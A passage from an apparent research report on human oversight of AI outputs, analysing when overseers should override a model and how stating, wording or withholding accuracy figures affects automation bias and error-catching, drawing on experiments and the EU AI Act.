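This comparison is fair only if both human figures come from majority votes, which they do. When the researchers replaced the AI's answers on the 280 sentences with majority votes, overall accuracy rose to 89.3%, so the votes must have been right on about 71% of those sentences. The 80.6% is less certain because an appendix to the same paper gives 84.7% for what appears to be the same vote. Using 84.7% would lower the 63% to 56%.

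Most overseers work alone, and individual raters were less accurate than the majority. They were right on 75.1% of all sentences, so a single rater who disagrees with the AI should expect the AI to be right 70% of the time. In a later round, individuals were right on 67.3% of the low-confidence sentences, so a rater who disagrees with the AI on one of those should expect it to be right 43% of the time. The advice is the same as before, but the case for overruling the AI on low-confidence sentences is weaker than it was for the majority.

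### Whether independence is a safe assumption

Jain and colleagues' data let us check whether the raters' errors were independent of the AI's. On the low-confidence sentences, individual raters were right on 71.3% of those the AI got right and 61.5% of those it got wrong. (The 71.3% matches the majority-vote figure by coincidence.) These two rates would be equal if the errors were independent, so the raters and the AI tended to fail on the same sentences. The two rates imply that the AI was right in 42% of disagreements, compared with 43% from the formula.

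The formula will usually understate the case for following whichever party is more accurate. With both accuracies held fixed, each additional mistake the two parties share removes one case where only the first is wrong and one where only the second is wrong. Disagreements become rarer, and the more accurate party is right in a larger share of those that remain.

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) reports counts from seven sets of medical decisions that allow a broader test. Clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw the output of a real or simulated AI, and then gave a final diagnosis. The percentages below come from those counts. An override means that a clinician disagreed with the AI and kept their own answer.

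| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | AI right in disagreements: formula | AI right in disagreements: actual | Overrides that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 56% | 56% | 46% |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 62% | 68% | 41% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 48% | 48% | 83% |
| Endoscopy: bleeding | 73% | 83% | 65% | 68% | 39% |
| Endoscopy: inflammation | 78% | 81% | 55% | 57% | 49% |
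| Endoscopy: ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 46% | 45% | 59% |
| Endoscopy: colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 45% | 42% | 79% |

The formula is within about three points of the actual figure in six of the seven tasks and six points off in the ECG task. Where it is noticeably off, it underestimates how often the more accurate party is right in a disagreement, as expected. Seven medical tasks can't show that it works everywhere, but it seems good enough for a first estimate. An employer that has recorded overseers' own answers can skip the formula and count how often the model was right in past disagreements, preferably for each type of case.

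### Why an overall figure misleads on the cases people see

Suppose an employer accepts the AI's confident answers automatically, sends the other 280 sentences (15%) to people, and tells them that the AI is 87.7% accurate. The AI is that accurate across all the sentences, but less accurate on the ones people receive. A team that knew its own majority vote was 71.3% accurate on those sentences would combine the two figures and conclude that the AI was right in 74% of disagreements, when it was right in only 38%. The team would get about 169 of the 280 sentences right by always following the AI and about 200 by ignoring it.

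The same problem can arise even when cases aren't routed by confidence. *The Checking Problem* (2026), which tested models on work for regulated firms, found that one model scored 0.927 across all workflows but 0.319 on reconciliation, where it had to decide whether a statement reconciled and find the size of any discrepancy. The overall score would badly mislead an overseer who handles only reconciliations.

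### Why the best use of an overall figure catches no errors

Now suppose the figure does apply to the cases an overseer sees, but she can't tell which outputs are suspect. She knows only that the model is 95% accurate and that she is 90% accurate. In 1,000 claims they disagree on about 140, and the model is right on 95 of those and she is right on 45. If she always follows the model, she gets 950 claims right. If she always keeps her own answer, she gets 900 right. Any random mixture falls in between, even if she follows the model in 68% of disagreements because it is right in 68% of them. Guo and colleagues set their baseline by the same reasoning, that a decision-maker who can't see the individual case does best by always following whichever party is better on average.

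So her most accurate policy is to approve everything, which catches none of the model's 50 errors. If she kept her own answer every time, she would catch 45 of them but also reject 95 correct outputs. Raees and Papangelis call the first policy compliance, and do not count it as appropriate reliance even when it improves performance. Overseers may well stop objecting anyway if their employer announces an accuracy figure like this one and asks only for accurate decisions.

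Because the overall figure is the same for every claim, it gives her as much reason to trust the 50 wrong outputs as the 950 correct ones. In signal-detection terms, it can move her criterion but contains nothing that would improve her discrimination. (It can help her choose when to defer if she knows which kinds of claims she herself is bad at, but that knowledge has to come from somewhere else.)

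To beat the model, she needs fairly strong evidence about the particular claim. Before she considers that evidence, the odds in a disagreement are 95 to 45 against her, or about 2.1 to 1. For example, a sign of a slow leak would justify an override only if it were more than 2.1 times as common in disagreements where she is right as in those where she is wrong. Campagner and colleagues prove that, in general, a person who leaves agreed answers alone improves on a more accurate model only when their overrides are right more often than wrong.

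The clinicians failed this test in all four tasks where the AI was better than they were, and their final accuracy was below the AI's in each. By Campagner and colleagues' counts, the clinicians kept their own answer in 68% to 87% of disagreements in those tasks. This counts against the researchers' suggestion that a strong AI erodes people's willingness to correct it, which they call a "dominance trap." The clinicians had some ability to choose the right cases to override. In the ECG task, 41% of their overrides were right, compared with the 32% expected from overriding at random. But that wasn't enough to make up for the AI's higher initial accuracy.

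Even a trustworthy confidence score for every case would not guarantee an improvement. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) study parties whose stated probabilities are calibrated, meaning that they match how often the outcomes occur. They prove that any fixed rule for combining those probabilities into a yes-or-no answer will sometimes do worse than the least accurate party, unless the rule always follows the same party. The rule can safely depart from that party only to follow another that is completely certain.

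A model whose confidence is calibrated across all its claims may not be calibrated on the claims an overseer disputes. Suppose a model gives 80% confidence to 100 claims and is right on 80 of them, and an overseer disputes 30. The model is right on only a third of the disputed claims if they include all 20 errors, and on all of them if they include none, but its stated confidence is 80% in both cases. The overseer can know which case applies only if someone has compared her answers and the model's with the truth on earlier cases.

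### When mistakes have different costs

The calculations so far treat a missed error and a false rejection as equally bad. If they aren't, the overseer should reject a disputed output when

cost of a missed error / cost of a false rejection > chance the model is right / chance it is wrong

where both chances are those given disagreement. For the 95% model and the 90% overseer, the right-hand side is 2.1. If approving a wrong output costs three times as much as rejecting a correct one, she should reject every output she disagrees with, even though the model will usually be right. Her accuracy will fall from 95% to 90%, and the insurer will be better off.

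A second reviewer changes the answer much more. Suppose each wrong decision costs $2,000, and each rejected claim goes to a colleague who always gets it right and costs $30 per claim. It is then worth rejecting any output with more than a 1.5% chance of being wrong. Per 1,000 claims, approving everything costs $100,000 and sending everything to the colleague costs $30,000. Sending only the 140 disputed claims costs $4,200, plus $10,000 for the five errors that the overseer and the model both make, for a total of $14,200 (excluding the overseer's time). The model is as accurate here as in the last section, where the best policy was never to object.

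Her time also matters when she is deciding whether to work through a claim at all. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2020) models this as a choice between accepting the AI's recommendation and solving the task oneself. In its example, a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −1, and solving the task oneself subtracts 0.5. Even a person who never makes mistakes should then accept any recommendation more than 75% likely to be right. If a wrong answer scored −9, the threshold would rise to 95%.

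### When accuracy in use differs from accuracy in testing

The calculations in this section are reliable only if the accuracy figures used in them are. Suppose the insurer's model was right on 95% of test claims but is right on only 85% of current ones, perhaps because a storm has brought in an unusual mix of damage. The chance that the model is right when it disagrees with the 90% overseer then drops from 68% to 39%, and the most accurate policy changes from always following the model to never following it. This change happens when the model's accuracy falls below the overseer's, so a small decline can cause it only if their accuracies were close to begin with.

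The test may also have been too small to show whether the model is more accurate than the overseer. A score of 95 out of 100 is compatible with a true accuracy from about 89% to 98%, a range that extends below the overseer's 90%.

The overseer's accuracy can change too. When Jain and colleagues ran a later round with the same pool of raters, who were now more practiced, individual accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. As a result, the same AI's chance of being right when it disagreed with a rater fell from 70% to 60%.

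Jain and colleagues also chose the 62% confidence cutoff because it was among those that gave the highest combined accuracy on the same sentences they used to report their results. The humans' lead on the 280 low-confidence sentences is therefore probably somewhat overstated, and the true figure for new sentences may be closer to 50% than the 38% calculated above. *The Checking Problem* avoids this bias by setting its confidence threshold on half of its cases and measuring the results on the other half, which is closer to an employer tuning a system on a pilot sample and then using it on new work.

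## Deciding whether to announce an overall accuracy figure

An overall accuracy figure can make an overseer more or less willing to object, but she can't use it to tell which outputs are wrong. An employer might reasonably conclude she is better off not hearing it. Whether that is right depends on how much the figure changes her decisions and what she would assume about the model without it.

### How descriptions of human advisers change deference

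The largest body of evidence concerns human advisers. Bailey and colleagues pooled 129 datasets covering 17,296 people and found an average weight of advice of 0.39. The weight was 0.32 when experimenters' descriptions suggested low quality, for example by calling the adviser a novice, and 0.37 when the descriptions were neutral. It rose to 0.48 when the descriptions suggested high quality, for example by calling the adviser an expert or presenting the advice as the average of several people's estimates. The judges' age, gender and culture had no detectable effect.

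The true effect of a flattering description may be smaller. Correcting for studies that may never have been published lowers the weight for "high-quality" advisers to 0.41 and the weight for neutral ones to 0.36, which cuts the gap from 11 points to 5. However, a separate test found no significant publication bias in either group, so the correction may be unnecessary. The effect of an unflattering description is also uncertain. In the main analysis, it lowers the weight slightly, but low and neutral descriptions are treated as equivalent in the paper's discussion.

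An experimenter can attach any label to any advice, so the description may not match the advice's real quality. An employer can also mislabel a model accidentally, for instance by repeating a vendor's figure from easier cases. Bailey and colleagues conclude that people respond to perceived quality and not to actual accuracy. Their evidence about actual accuracy is weak, since they could code it for only 35% of their results and left it out of the main analysis.

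A wrong label could make the overseer's final estimates less accurate, as the repair estimates from the previous section show. Her typical error was $400 and the model's was $200, with independent errors. If she gave the model the average weight for a "high-quality" adviser (0.48), her final estimates would have a typical error of $229. With the weight for a "low-quality" adviser (0.32), it would be $279. If the model's typical error were $800 instead, the "high-quality" label would give her a typical error of $437, which is worse than working alone, and the "low-quality" label would give her $374.

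These studies all measured the weight of advice, so they cannot show whether a description changes how many errors people catch.

### The speed-dating experiments

Yin and colleagues ran an experiment on stated accuracy with 1,994 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. For each of 40 speed dates, people predicted the outcome, saw the model's prediction and could then revise their own. One group received no accuracy figure. The others read that the model had been right on 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of a large set of earlier cases, and saw a reminder with every prediction.

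All four figures were true. The researchers built four models with those accuracies on 500 test cases and used 40 dates on which all four made the same predictions, so everyone saw identical outputs and only the stated figure differed. After 20 dates, a feedback screen showed each person their own accuracy so far and the model's, which was always 80%.

In the first half, people told that the model was 90% or 95% accurate followed it more than people told 60% or 70% or given no figure. The paper shows the group averages only in charts, with axes that run from 73% to 89% for the agreement rate and from 20% to 60% for the switch rate. Stated accuracy accounted for 3.6% of the variation between people in agreement and 6.1% of the variation in switching. After the feedback screen, these shares fell to 0.7% and 1.4%. Both effects were still statistically significant, but two stated accuracies now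 had to be much further apart to produce a detectable difference in switching. A bonus of ten cents per correct answer made no detectable difference in either half.

People who had read that the model was 95% accurate learned from the feedback screen that it had been right only 80% of the time. They still agreed with it more in the second half, as did every other group. An exploratory analysis suggests that people were comparing the model with themselves rather than with its stated accuracy. Only 68 of the 1,994 participants had matched or beaten the model in the first half. Some people who had read that the model was 60% accurate scored between 60% and 80% themselves, so the screen showed them that the model was better than they were. Their switch rate rose by 15 percentage points without the bonus and by 11 with it.

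The feedback screen may therefore have worked largely by showing people how poor their own predictions were. The experiment can't confirm this, because everyone saw their own accuracy and the model's at the same time. But an employer who gives overseers similar feedback should expect the less accurate ones to defer more, even if the model has done worse than its stated accuracy.

Two follow-up experiments varied the accuracy people observed. In the first, 757 people read that the model was 60% or 90% accurate, and it then got either 55% or 100% of the first 20 dates right. After this feedback, the stated figure still affected deference among people who had seen a perfect record, but it no longer had a detectable effect among those who had seen 55%.

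In the second follow-up, 1,042 people read that a model's accuracy was 50% or 90%, then saw it get 55%, 80% or 100% of the first 20 dates right. Everyone received the same outputs in the second half. People who had seen a better record switched more often, whichever figure they had read. This time the stated figure affected switching even among people who had seen 55% accuracy, probably because 50% and 90% are further apart than 60% and 90%. A poor record seems to weaken the effect of a stated figure without always removing it.

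None of the three experiments reports a catch rate. In the main experiment, the model made the same eight mistakes for every participant, so a catch rate could be calculated from the raw data.

### When the figure is lower than people expect

*The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024) tested lower figures. Its 545 participants read transcripts of *To Tell the Truth*, a game show in which three contestants claim to be the same person and two are lying. Each participant guessed the real person in five transcripts, then saw an AI's guesses and could switch to them. The researchers chose the transcripts so that the AI was right on one, two or three of the five. About half the participants learned the AI's score before deciding whether to switch.

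| AI's accuracy | Switched, score hidden | Switched, score shown | Final accuracy, score hidden (change from first guesses) | Final accuracy, score shown (change from first guesses) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 14% | 26% (−5 points) | 25% (0) |
| 40% | 24% | 17% | 38% (−2) | 44% (+2) |
| 60% | 25% | 23% | 48% (+10) | 46% (+10) |

(The switching figures are shares of all transcripts, not only of disagreements, so they are not comparable with those of Yin and colleagues.)

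People who didn't know the score relied on all three versions of the AI about equally. When asked to estimate it, they typically guessed that the AI had been right on three of the five transcripts, or 60%. Showing a score of 60% therefore changed little, while showing 20% or 40% made people switch less.

This suggests that an accuracy figure changes deference when it differs from what people already assume. The speed-dating results fit that explanation, since people who received no figure behaved much like those who read a figure of 60% or 70%. If an employer withholds the figure, overseers have to rely on their own guess.

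The evidence that disclosure improved people's decisions is weaker than the paper's abstract implies. Bhattacharya and colleagues write that the low-quality AI made people perform below their own ability, and that their performance recovered once they knew how good the AI was. That conclusion compares each group's final guesses with its own first guesses. The two groups with the 20% AI ended up about equally accurate, but the informed group's first guesses were less accurate. The clearest benefit was with the 40% AI, where informed people's final guesses were six points more accurate than uninformed people's.

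The participants also had better information than most overseers will have. Their accuracy figure described the same five transcripts they were judging, whereas an employer's figure comes from other cases. The study measured switching and final accuracy but not the catch rate. With three contestants to choose from, a person could reject the AI's wrong guess and still pick another liar.

### True and false figures

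*The Value of AI Guidance in Human Examination of Synthetically-Generated Faces* (Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which people judged whether face images were real or computer-generated, with an AI's verdict shown above each image. Some also saw a claim that the AI was right 60% or 90% of the time, which was true for half of them and false for the rest. Each group had 50 people.

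The paper reports accuracy and agreement but no catch rates. For questions with two possible answers, however, these figures are enough to calculate the catch rate if the AI's own accuracy is known:

catch rate = ½ + (final accuracy − agreement rate) / (2 × AI's error rate)

This works because correct outputs that people accept count equally toward accuracy and agreement, so subtracting one from the other leaves only the wrong outputs. The last two columns of the table come from this calculation.

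| AI's real accuracy | Figure shown | Agreement rate | Final accuracy | Catch rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | None | 56% | 60% | 56% | 36% |
| 60% | 60% | 56% | 60% | 55% | 37% |
| 60% | 90% (false) | 60% | 61% | 52% | 33% |
| 90% | None | 63% | 63% | 52% | 36% |
| 90% | 60% (false) | 62% | 62% | 50% | 36% |
| 90% | 90% | 65% | 65% | 49% | 33% |

With either AI, people shown a 90% accuracy figure agreed with it slightly more than people shown 60%. They rejected fewer correct outputs and caught slightly fewer wrong ones, as expected if a high figure makes people more willing to accept outputs without making them better at telling correct outputs from wrong ones. But these differences are small and could be due to chance. The paper reports no significance tests for them, and the gap in agreement is only about 1.3 times its standard error with each AI. The groups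 using the AI that was actually 90% accurate also saw only about 90 wrong outputs each, so their catch rates are very imprecise.

Boyd and colleagues also conclude that people can sense how good an AI is without seeing an accuracy figure, because agreement was seven points higher with the 90% AI than with the 60% one. About four of those points would appear even if people ignored the AI, because someone who is right 56% of the time, as these participants were without help, will agree more often with a more accurate AI by chance. Rising agreement therefore doesn't prove to an employer that overseers have noticed a model improving.

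Understating a model's accuracy to keep overseers alert would mislead them for very little gain. People who read the false claim that the 90% accurate AI was only 60% accurate caught about one percentage point more of its errors, which is well within chance, and rejected about three points more of its correct outputs.

### Language models and expert overseers

Most of this evidence comes from members of the public working with older systems that gave one-word answers. Jones and colleagues found no earlier study of persuasion by language models that had systematically varied the adviser's stated or observed accuracy. Their own experiments varied only observed accuracy. Participants relied heavily on the language model from the start, and relied on it less only after seeing evidence of mistakes. In one experiment, participants trusted language models 83% of the time and human advisers 65%.

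If people now expect more of AI than they did in 2019, announcing 90% accuracy may no longer raise deference, and could lower it among overseers who had assumed the model was almost never wrong.

Several medical studies have tested how experts respond to wrong outputs, which comes closer to measuring how often people catch errors. The review *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* reports that clinicians reading chest X-rays, including experts, followed incorrect AI advice even when told the system was unreliable. A warning can therefore leave many errors uncaught even if it reduces deference on average.

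Another review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. Both groups may have caught somewhat more of the wrong suggestions than these figures imply, because a radiologist could reject a wrong suggestion and then choose another wrong rating. The design doesn't show how much the ten correct suggestions at the start contributed to the drop in accuracy.

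Expertise seems to help, but how much varies. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, readers saw brain scans on which the AI had marked aneurysms that weren't there. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these scans as unremarkable without the false marks and 23% with them. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable either way, although each figure rests on only 30 readings. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with online workers on an educational task. When both groups saw only the AI's label, the over-reliance rate was 66% for tutors and 76% for online workers.

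Good overall accuracy can hide how rarely people catch an AI's mistakes. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people who solved visual reasoning puzzles alone were right 25% of the time, and several kinds of AI support raised this to between 54% and 61%. But with every kind of support, people recovered from the AI's mistakes in at most 38% of cases.

### What the EU AI Act requires

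In the European Union, the law will settle part of this question for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 15 of the AI Act, as published in 2024, requires the provider (usually the developer) to state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and which metrics were used. Article 13 requires the instructions to also describe known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect the expected accuracy.

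Article 14, on human oversight, requires the provider to supply the system in a way that lets overseers understand its capacities and limitations, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override its outputs. Article 26 requires the organization using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timetable guide that its research service updated in October 2026, lists their start date as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring. For AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. Most of the Act's other rules have applied since 2 August 2026. Lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. Only one of those standards,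 on quality management, had been published by October 2026.

The insurer's model probably falls outside the high-risk rules, because the insurance entry in Annex III covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, not decisions about water damage.

Where the rules apply, the employer must receive the accuracy figure, but the Act doesn't require it to appear beside every output. An employer who never shared it with overseers would still find it hard to argue that the overseers understood the system's limitations. The chest X-ray result suggests that telling overseers about automation bias will not be enough to prevent it.

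### Announcing, withholding or delaying the figure

The best argument for announcing the figure is that overseers are responsible for what they approve, so they have a fair claim to know how often the model is wrong. Without the figure, they will still form some expectation of the model's accuracy, perhaps from a sales brochure. If the model is worse than they expect, the true figure should make them rely on it less.

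The case for withholding an overall accuracy figure is strongest when the model is more accurate than overseers expect. A high figure will then tend to make them accept more of the model's outputs, including the errors they are there to catch. The figure may also be out of date, and overseers who rarely get feedback are unlikely to find out. But overseers will still have expectations about the model's accuracy without the figure, and withholding it won't help them catch errors if they already overestimate the model.

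A reasonable compromise is to delay the figure until overseers have judged a batch of practice cases and seen how they and the model did. The speed-dating results give this some support, because stated accuracy accounted for less than a quarter as much of the variation in switching after the feedback screen as before it. However, people also agreed with the model more after that screen, so feedback does not make overseers more skeptical in general.

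A practice batch can mislead too. If a model is 95% accurate, about 36% of overseers would see no errors in 20 random cases, while about 8% would see three or more and might decide the model was poor. Yin and colleagues warn against judging a model on so few cases. The practice batch should be larger than the one they used. Overseers should also hear the overall figure before they start live work, so that they don't mistake a lucky or unlucky sample for the model's usual performance.

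Before deciding, an employer can survey overseers on how accurate they think the model is, preferably well before they review any cases. When Bhattacharya and colleagues asked some extra groups this question just before showing them the AI's guesses, asking changed how often people switched to the least accurate AI.

If the model's true accuracy is lower than most overseers guess, the employer should announce the figure at once. If it is higher, announcing it will probably lead overseers to reject fewer correct outputs but also catch fewer errors, so the decision depends on how much a false rejection costs compared with a missed error. An insurer that loses $2,000 on a wrong decision and pays $30 for a second review should not announce a figure higher than its overseers expect.

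That insurer should still give its overseers the true figure, because they are entitled to it. It could tell them during training, after a practice batch, and leave the figure off the claims screen. Yin and colleagues displayed the figure with every output, as did Boyd and colleagues, so their results may overstate the effect of mentioning it once. To find out, the insurer would have to measure the share of errors its own overseers catch.

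## Wording the accuracy figure

An employer can word the same accuracy figure in several ways. The insurer could say that its model is correct on 95% of claims, wrong on 5%, or wrong on 5 in every 100. These statements are logically equivalent. The insurer could also add a comparison with a familiar risk, the model's most common kind of mistake, or a reminder that AI can be wrong. Researchers have tested several of these options, but they usually measured trust or deference, and few reported how many errors people caught.

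### "Correct" and "incorrect"

People often judge the same fact differently depending on whether it is described positively or negatively. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) cites an experiment by Levin and colleagues in which participants rated a medical treatment as more effective when they read that it had a 50% success rate than when they read that it had a 50% failure rate.

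People may also discount the number itself. When they choose between monetary gambles, they typically give high probabilities too little weight and low ones too much. A weighting function from prospect theory, a model of how people make risky choices, describes this pattern:

w(p) = p^γ / [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ)

Here p is the stated probability and w(p) is the weight people give it. If γ is 1, they take the figure at face value. Suppose that people weigh accuracy figures as they weigh the odds of a gamble, and that γ is 0.75. They would then treat 95% as about 88%, 80% as about 71% and 10% as about 16%.

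A discount of seven points can be enough to change a decision. As calculated earlier, a 90% accurate overseer should expect a 95% accurate model to be right in 68% of their disagreements. If she treats the 95% as 88%, she will expect it to be right in only 45% and will side with herself. (If she also marks down her own 90%, to about 81%, the figure goes back up to 63%.)

The function doesn't explain why "incorrect" would make people more careful. In this illustration, people would treat a model described as 95% correct as if it were wrong about 12% of the time. If the same curve applies to error rates, they would treat a model described as 5% incorrect as if it were wrong about 10% of the time, which is slightly more favorable to the model.

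Experiments with gambles also can't show whether people find errors, because someone valuing a gamble has only the percentage, while an overseer has a claim file that may contain evidence of a mistake.

Vicente and Matute also describe mixed results from earlier experiments with automated aids. Lacson and colleagues found that people searching for a letter among other letters used an aid differently when it was described as "80% correct" than when it was described as "20% incorrect". Kim and Song found no difference between the positive and negative wordings, but people who read either one were less willing to accept the AI's recommendations than people who read no figure.

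Vicente and Matute's own first experiment comes closer to oversight. They asked 175 students to play clinicians and classify tissue samples by whether dark or light cells were in the majority. An AI recommendation appeared above each of 60 samples. It was wrong on ten of them, always for the same mix of cells. Before starting, one group read that 20% of the recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and a third read no figure. (The true error rate was 16.7%.) The paper's error rates for each type of sample give these results:

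| What people read | Catch rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
| "20% … are wrong" | 87% | 2% |
| "80% … are correct" | 80% | 1% |
| No figure | 71% | 1% |

The difference between the two wordings was far from statistically significant, although the order is consistent with the idea that mentioning errors makes people look for them. The only significant difference between groups was between "20% wrong" and no figure, and it appeared only in the second half of the AI-assisted samples. The abstract therefore overstates the result when it says that emphasizing errors worked better than emphasizing accuracy.

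Participants caught more of the AI's errors with almost no increase in false rejections, probably because the task was easy enough that anyone who looked carefully could see the right answer. They had to pass a practice test first, and in a later experiment people without AI misclassified only 4% of the samples on which the AI gave wrong advice. On a water-damage claim that is hard to judge, greater suspicion would probably lead to more false rejections as well.

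At the end, participants estimated how often the AI had been wrong. The "80% correct" group guessed 35%, the "20% wrong" group 27% and the group with no figure 22%. The "80% correct" group had the lowest opinion of the AI but did not catch the most errors. An employer who chose between wordings by asking overseers how reliable they thought the model was could easily pick the less effective one.

### General warnings that AI can be wrong

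A general warning is simpler than a percentage and doesn't go out of date. Vicente and Matute tested one in their next two experiments, which used the same task with adults recruited online. All participants read that AI recommendations can help reduce human error. Half of those who then worked with the AI also read that such systems are not infallible and can make biased or wrong recommendations.

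In the first of these experiments, with 198 people, the warning reduced the share of wrong recommendations that participants followed from about 30% to about 17%. In the second, which was nearly identical, the share was 35% without the warning and 32% with it, and the difference was not significant. Pooling the two experiments gives 32% without the warning and 24% with it, or catch rates of 68% and 76%.

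The second experiment also tested people after the AI was switched off. Those who had worked with it unwarned made its characteristic mistake on 24% of the relevant samples, compared with 15% for those who had been warned and 6% for people who had never had AI help. Only the unwarned group did significantly worse than the people who had never had AI help. The warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly, so the evidence that the warning reduced these mistakes is suggestive at best.

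Vicente and Matute also describe an experiment by Vered and colleagues in which people followed an AI's wrong recommendations even after reading that its advice was not always correct. A general warning takes little effort and may help when overseers can easily check the answer themselves, but an employer cannot rely on it as a safeguard.

### Counts

People often understand counts, such as "5 in 100", better than percentages. Lai and Tan tested a count in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), a study of fake reviews whose data Guo and colleagues reanalyzed. The model was right on 87% of the reviews. Without its help, participants were right on 51%, about the same as guessing. Seeing the model's answers raised this to 62%, and adding the true accuracy figure raised it to 75%.

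Other groups read false figures of 70%, 60% or 50%. Even people who read 50% followed the model more than people who read no figure, although a model with that accuracy would be useless on a question with two possible answers. Adding that this meant the model was "correct 5 out of 10 times" lowered agreement by about 10% and final accuracy by about 7%, to about the same levels as with no figure.

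If those drops are percentage points, the formula from the previous section implies that the count raised the catch rate by roughly 12 points and the false rejection rate by roughly 10, though rounding alone could move the first figure by about four points. So the count seems to have made people more willing to object, with little sign that they got better at choosing when to do so.

It is unclear whether a count would have the same effect for an accurate model. "5 out of 10" may have worked because it made it obvious that the model was no better than chance. "95 out of 100" makes it equally obvious that the model is usually right, and could lead overseers to accept more of its predictions. A count of errors, such as "5 wrong in 100", draws attention to the mistakes instead, but Lai and Tan did not test one. Stating accuracy in any form may also have a less dependable effect than their results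 suggest. In *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020), a later study of deceptive reviews, neither guidelines nor an accuracy statement significantly increased people's trust in the model.

### Analogies

People may also respond weakly to accuracy figures because they don't understand them. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023), in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, tested this with 281 people who each decided ten loan applications. Participants first decided alone, then saw the system's recommendation and decided again. One group saw only the recommendation. Another also read that the system was 75% accurate. People in a third group read the figure with different analogies, which compared it to the accuracy of five-day weather forecasts, the AstraZeneca vaccine's protection against covid, or the punctuality of French trains.

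Neither the figure nor the analogies significantly changed the agreement rate or the switch rate. Final accuracy was 54% with the recommendation alone, 55% with the figure and 48% with an analogy, and the drop in the analogy group was statistically significant.

Participants who knew the subject of their analogy well rated the system as easier to understand and the analogy as more useful. But the analogy group as a whole did not report understanding the system better than the other groups. Of its 102 members, 57 commented negatively on the analogies, and 14 of those said the percentage was clear enough on its own. One person distrusted the system because they distrusted weather forecasts.

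In a second study, 248 people decided four applications with each analogy. They were much less familiar with French trains than with forecasts or vaccines, but relied on the system about equally whichever analogy they saw. Every decision came with an analogy, so this study can't show whether an analogy is better than a bare percentage.

He, Buijsman and Gadiraju describe their participants as under-relying on the system, but participants also over-relied on it. In the first study, they made an average of 4.8 mistakes each, about half of them from accepting a wrong recommendation. The system was wrong on three of the ten applications, so participants must have accepted about 2.4 of the three and caught only about 20% of the system's errors. They also rejected about a third of the correct recommendations. People who reject correct recommendations at a higher rate than wrong ones need help judging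 loans, which a clearer accuracy figure can't provide.

### Whether people overrate their own skill

He, Buijsman and Gadiraju suspect that participants, even if they understood the figure, did not follow the system more because they overrated their own skill at judging loans. Someone who believes she is right 80% of the time has no reason to defer to a system that is right 75% of the time. In a pilot test, 20 people who worked without the system were right only 43% of the time, so participants could easily have overestimated themselves. But the researchers did not ask participants how good they thought they were.

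In a companion study, *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023), 249 people answered logic questions with advice from an AI that was right two thirds of the time. After six questions, they estimated how many they had got right. Those who overestimated their score had switched to the AI's answer in 32% of disagreements, compared with 53% for those who estimated it correctly.

This fits the explanation but doesn't establish it. Rejecting good advice lowers a person's score, which makes her estimate more likely to be too high, so the reluctance to switch could have produced some of the overestimation. The overestimators also kept their own correct answers less often than people who judged themselves accurately (27% of the time, compared with 41%), which is odd if their problem was too much faith in themselves.

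The researchers then gave some participants a short tutorial, with the correct answers to four more questions and explanations of any mistakes. On the next six questions, overestimators adopted 36% of the correct advice they needed, up from 24%, and resisted 52% of the wrong advice, up from 29%. Underestimators' final accuracy fell from 73% to 55%. The researchers suggest that the tutorial made underestimators feel superior to the AI, but luck may be a simpler explanation. People who underestimate their score on six questions have often scored unusually well, and those who overestimate it unusually badly, so both groups' scores would tend to move toward the average even without a tutorial. The tutorial had no significant effect when everyone who received it was compared with everyone who didn't.

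A better test would change people's confidence directly and compare them with a control group. The third study in *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) does this by giving people feedback on how well their confidence matches their results while they predict incomes with an AI's help.

If the problem is that overseers overrate their own skill, the natural remedy is to state the model's accuracy next to theirs. The speed-dating experiments support this indirectly, because people agreed with the model more after seeing both scores. For the insurer, the statement might read "On the same test claims, the model was right 95% of the time and our overseers 90%." This would probably increase deference, which is useful if overseers reject too many correct outputs but may be risky if the insurer needs them to catch more errors.

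### Ranges and series of results

Giving a range would be more honest than giving a single figure when the test was small, but there is little evidence on how people respond to ranges. The nearest comparison is an experiment by You and colleagues, which He, Kuiper and Gadiraju summarize. People saw an adviser's past performance either as one average or as a series of results. The series reduced their preference for an algorithm's advice over a person's, which You and colleagues attribute to the extra effort of taking in several numbers. A range has only two numbers, so it may not have the same effect.

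### Naming the type of error

Two models with the same overall accuracy can make different kinds of mistakes. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, studied this with 70 adults who searched sonar images of the seafloor for mines. A detection system drew a box around anything it classified as a mine. The researchers varied the balance of its errors while keeping its accuracy at 83% of images. With one setting, it gave false alarms on 12% of the images without a mine and missed 22% of the mines. With the other, it gave false alarms on 24% and missed 10%.

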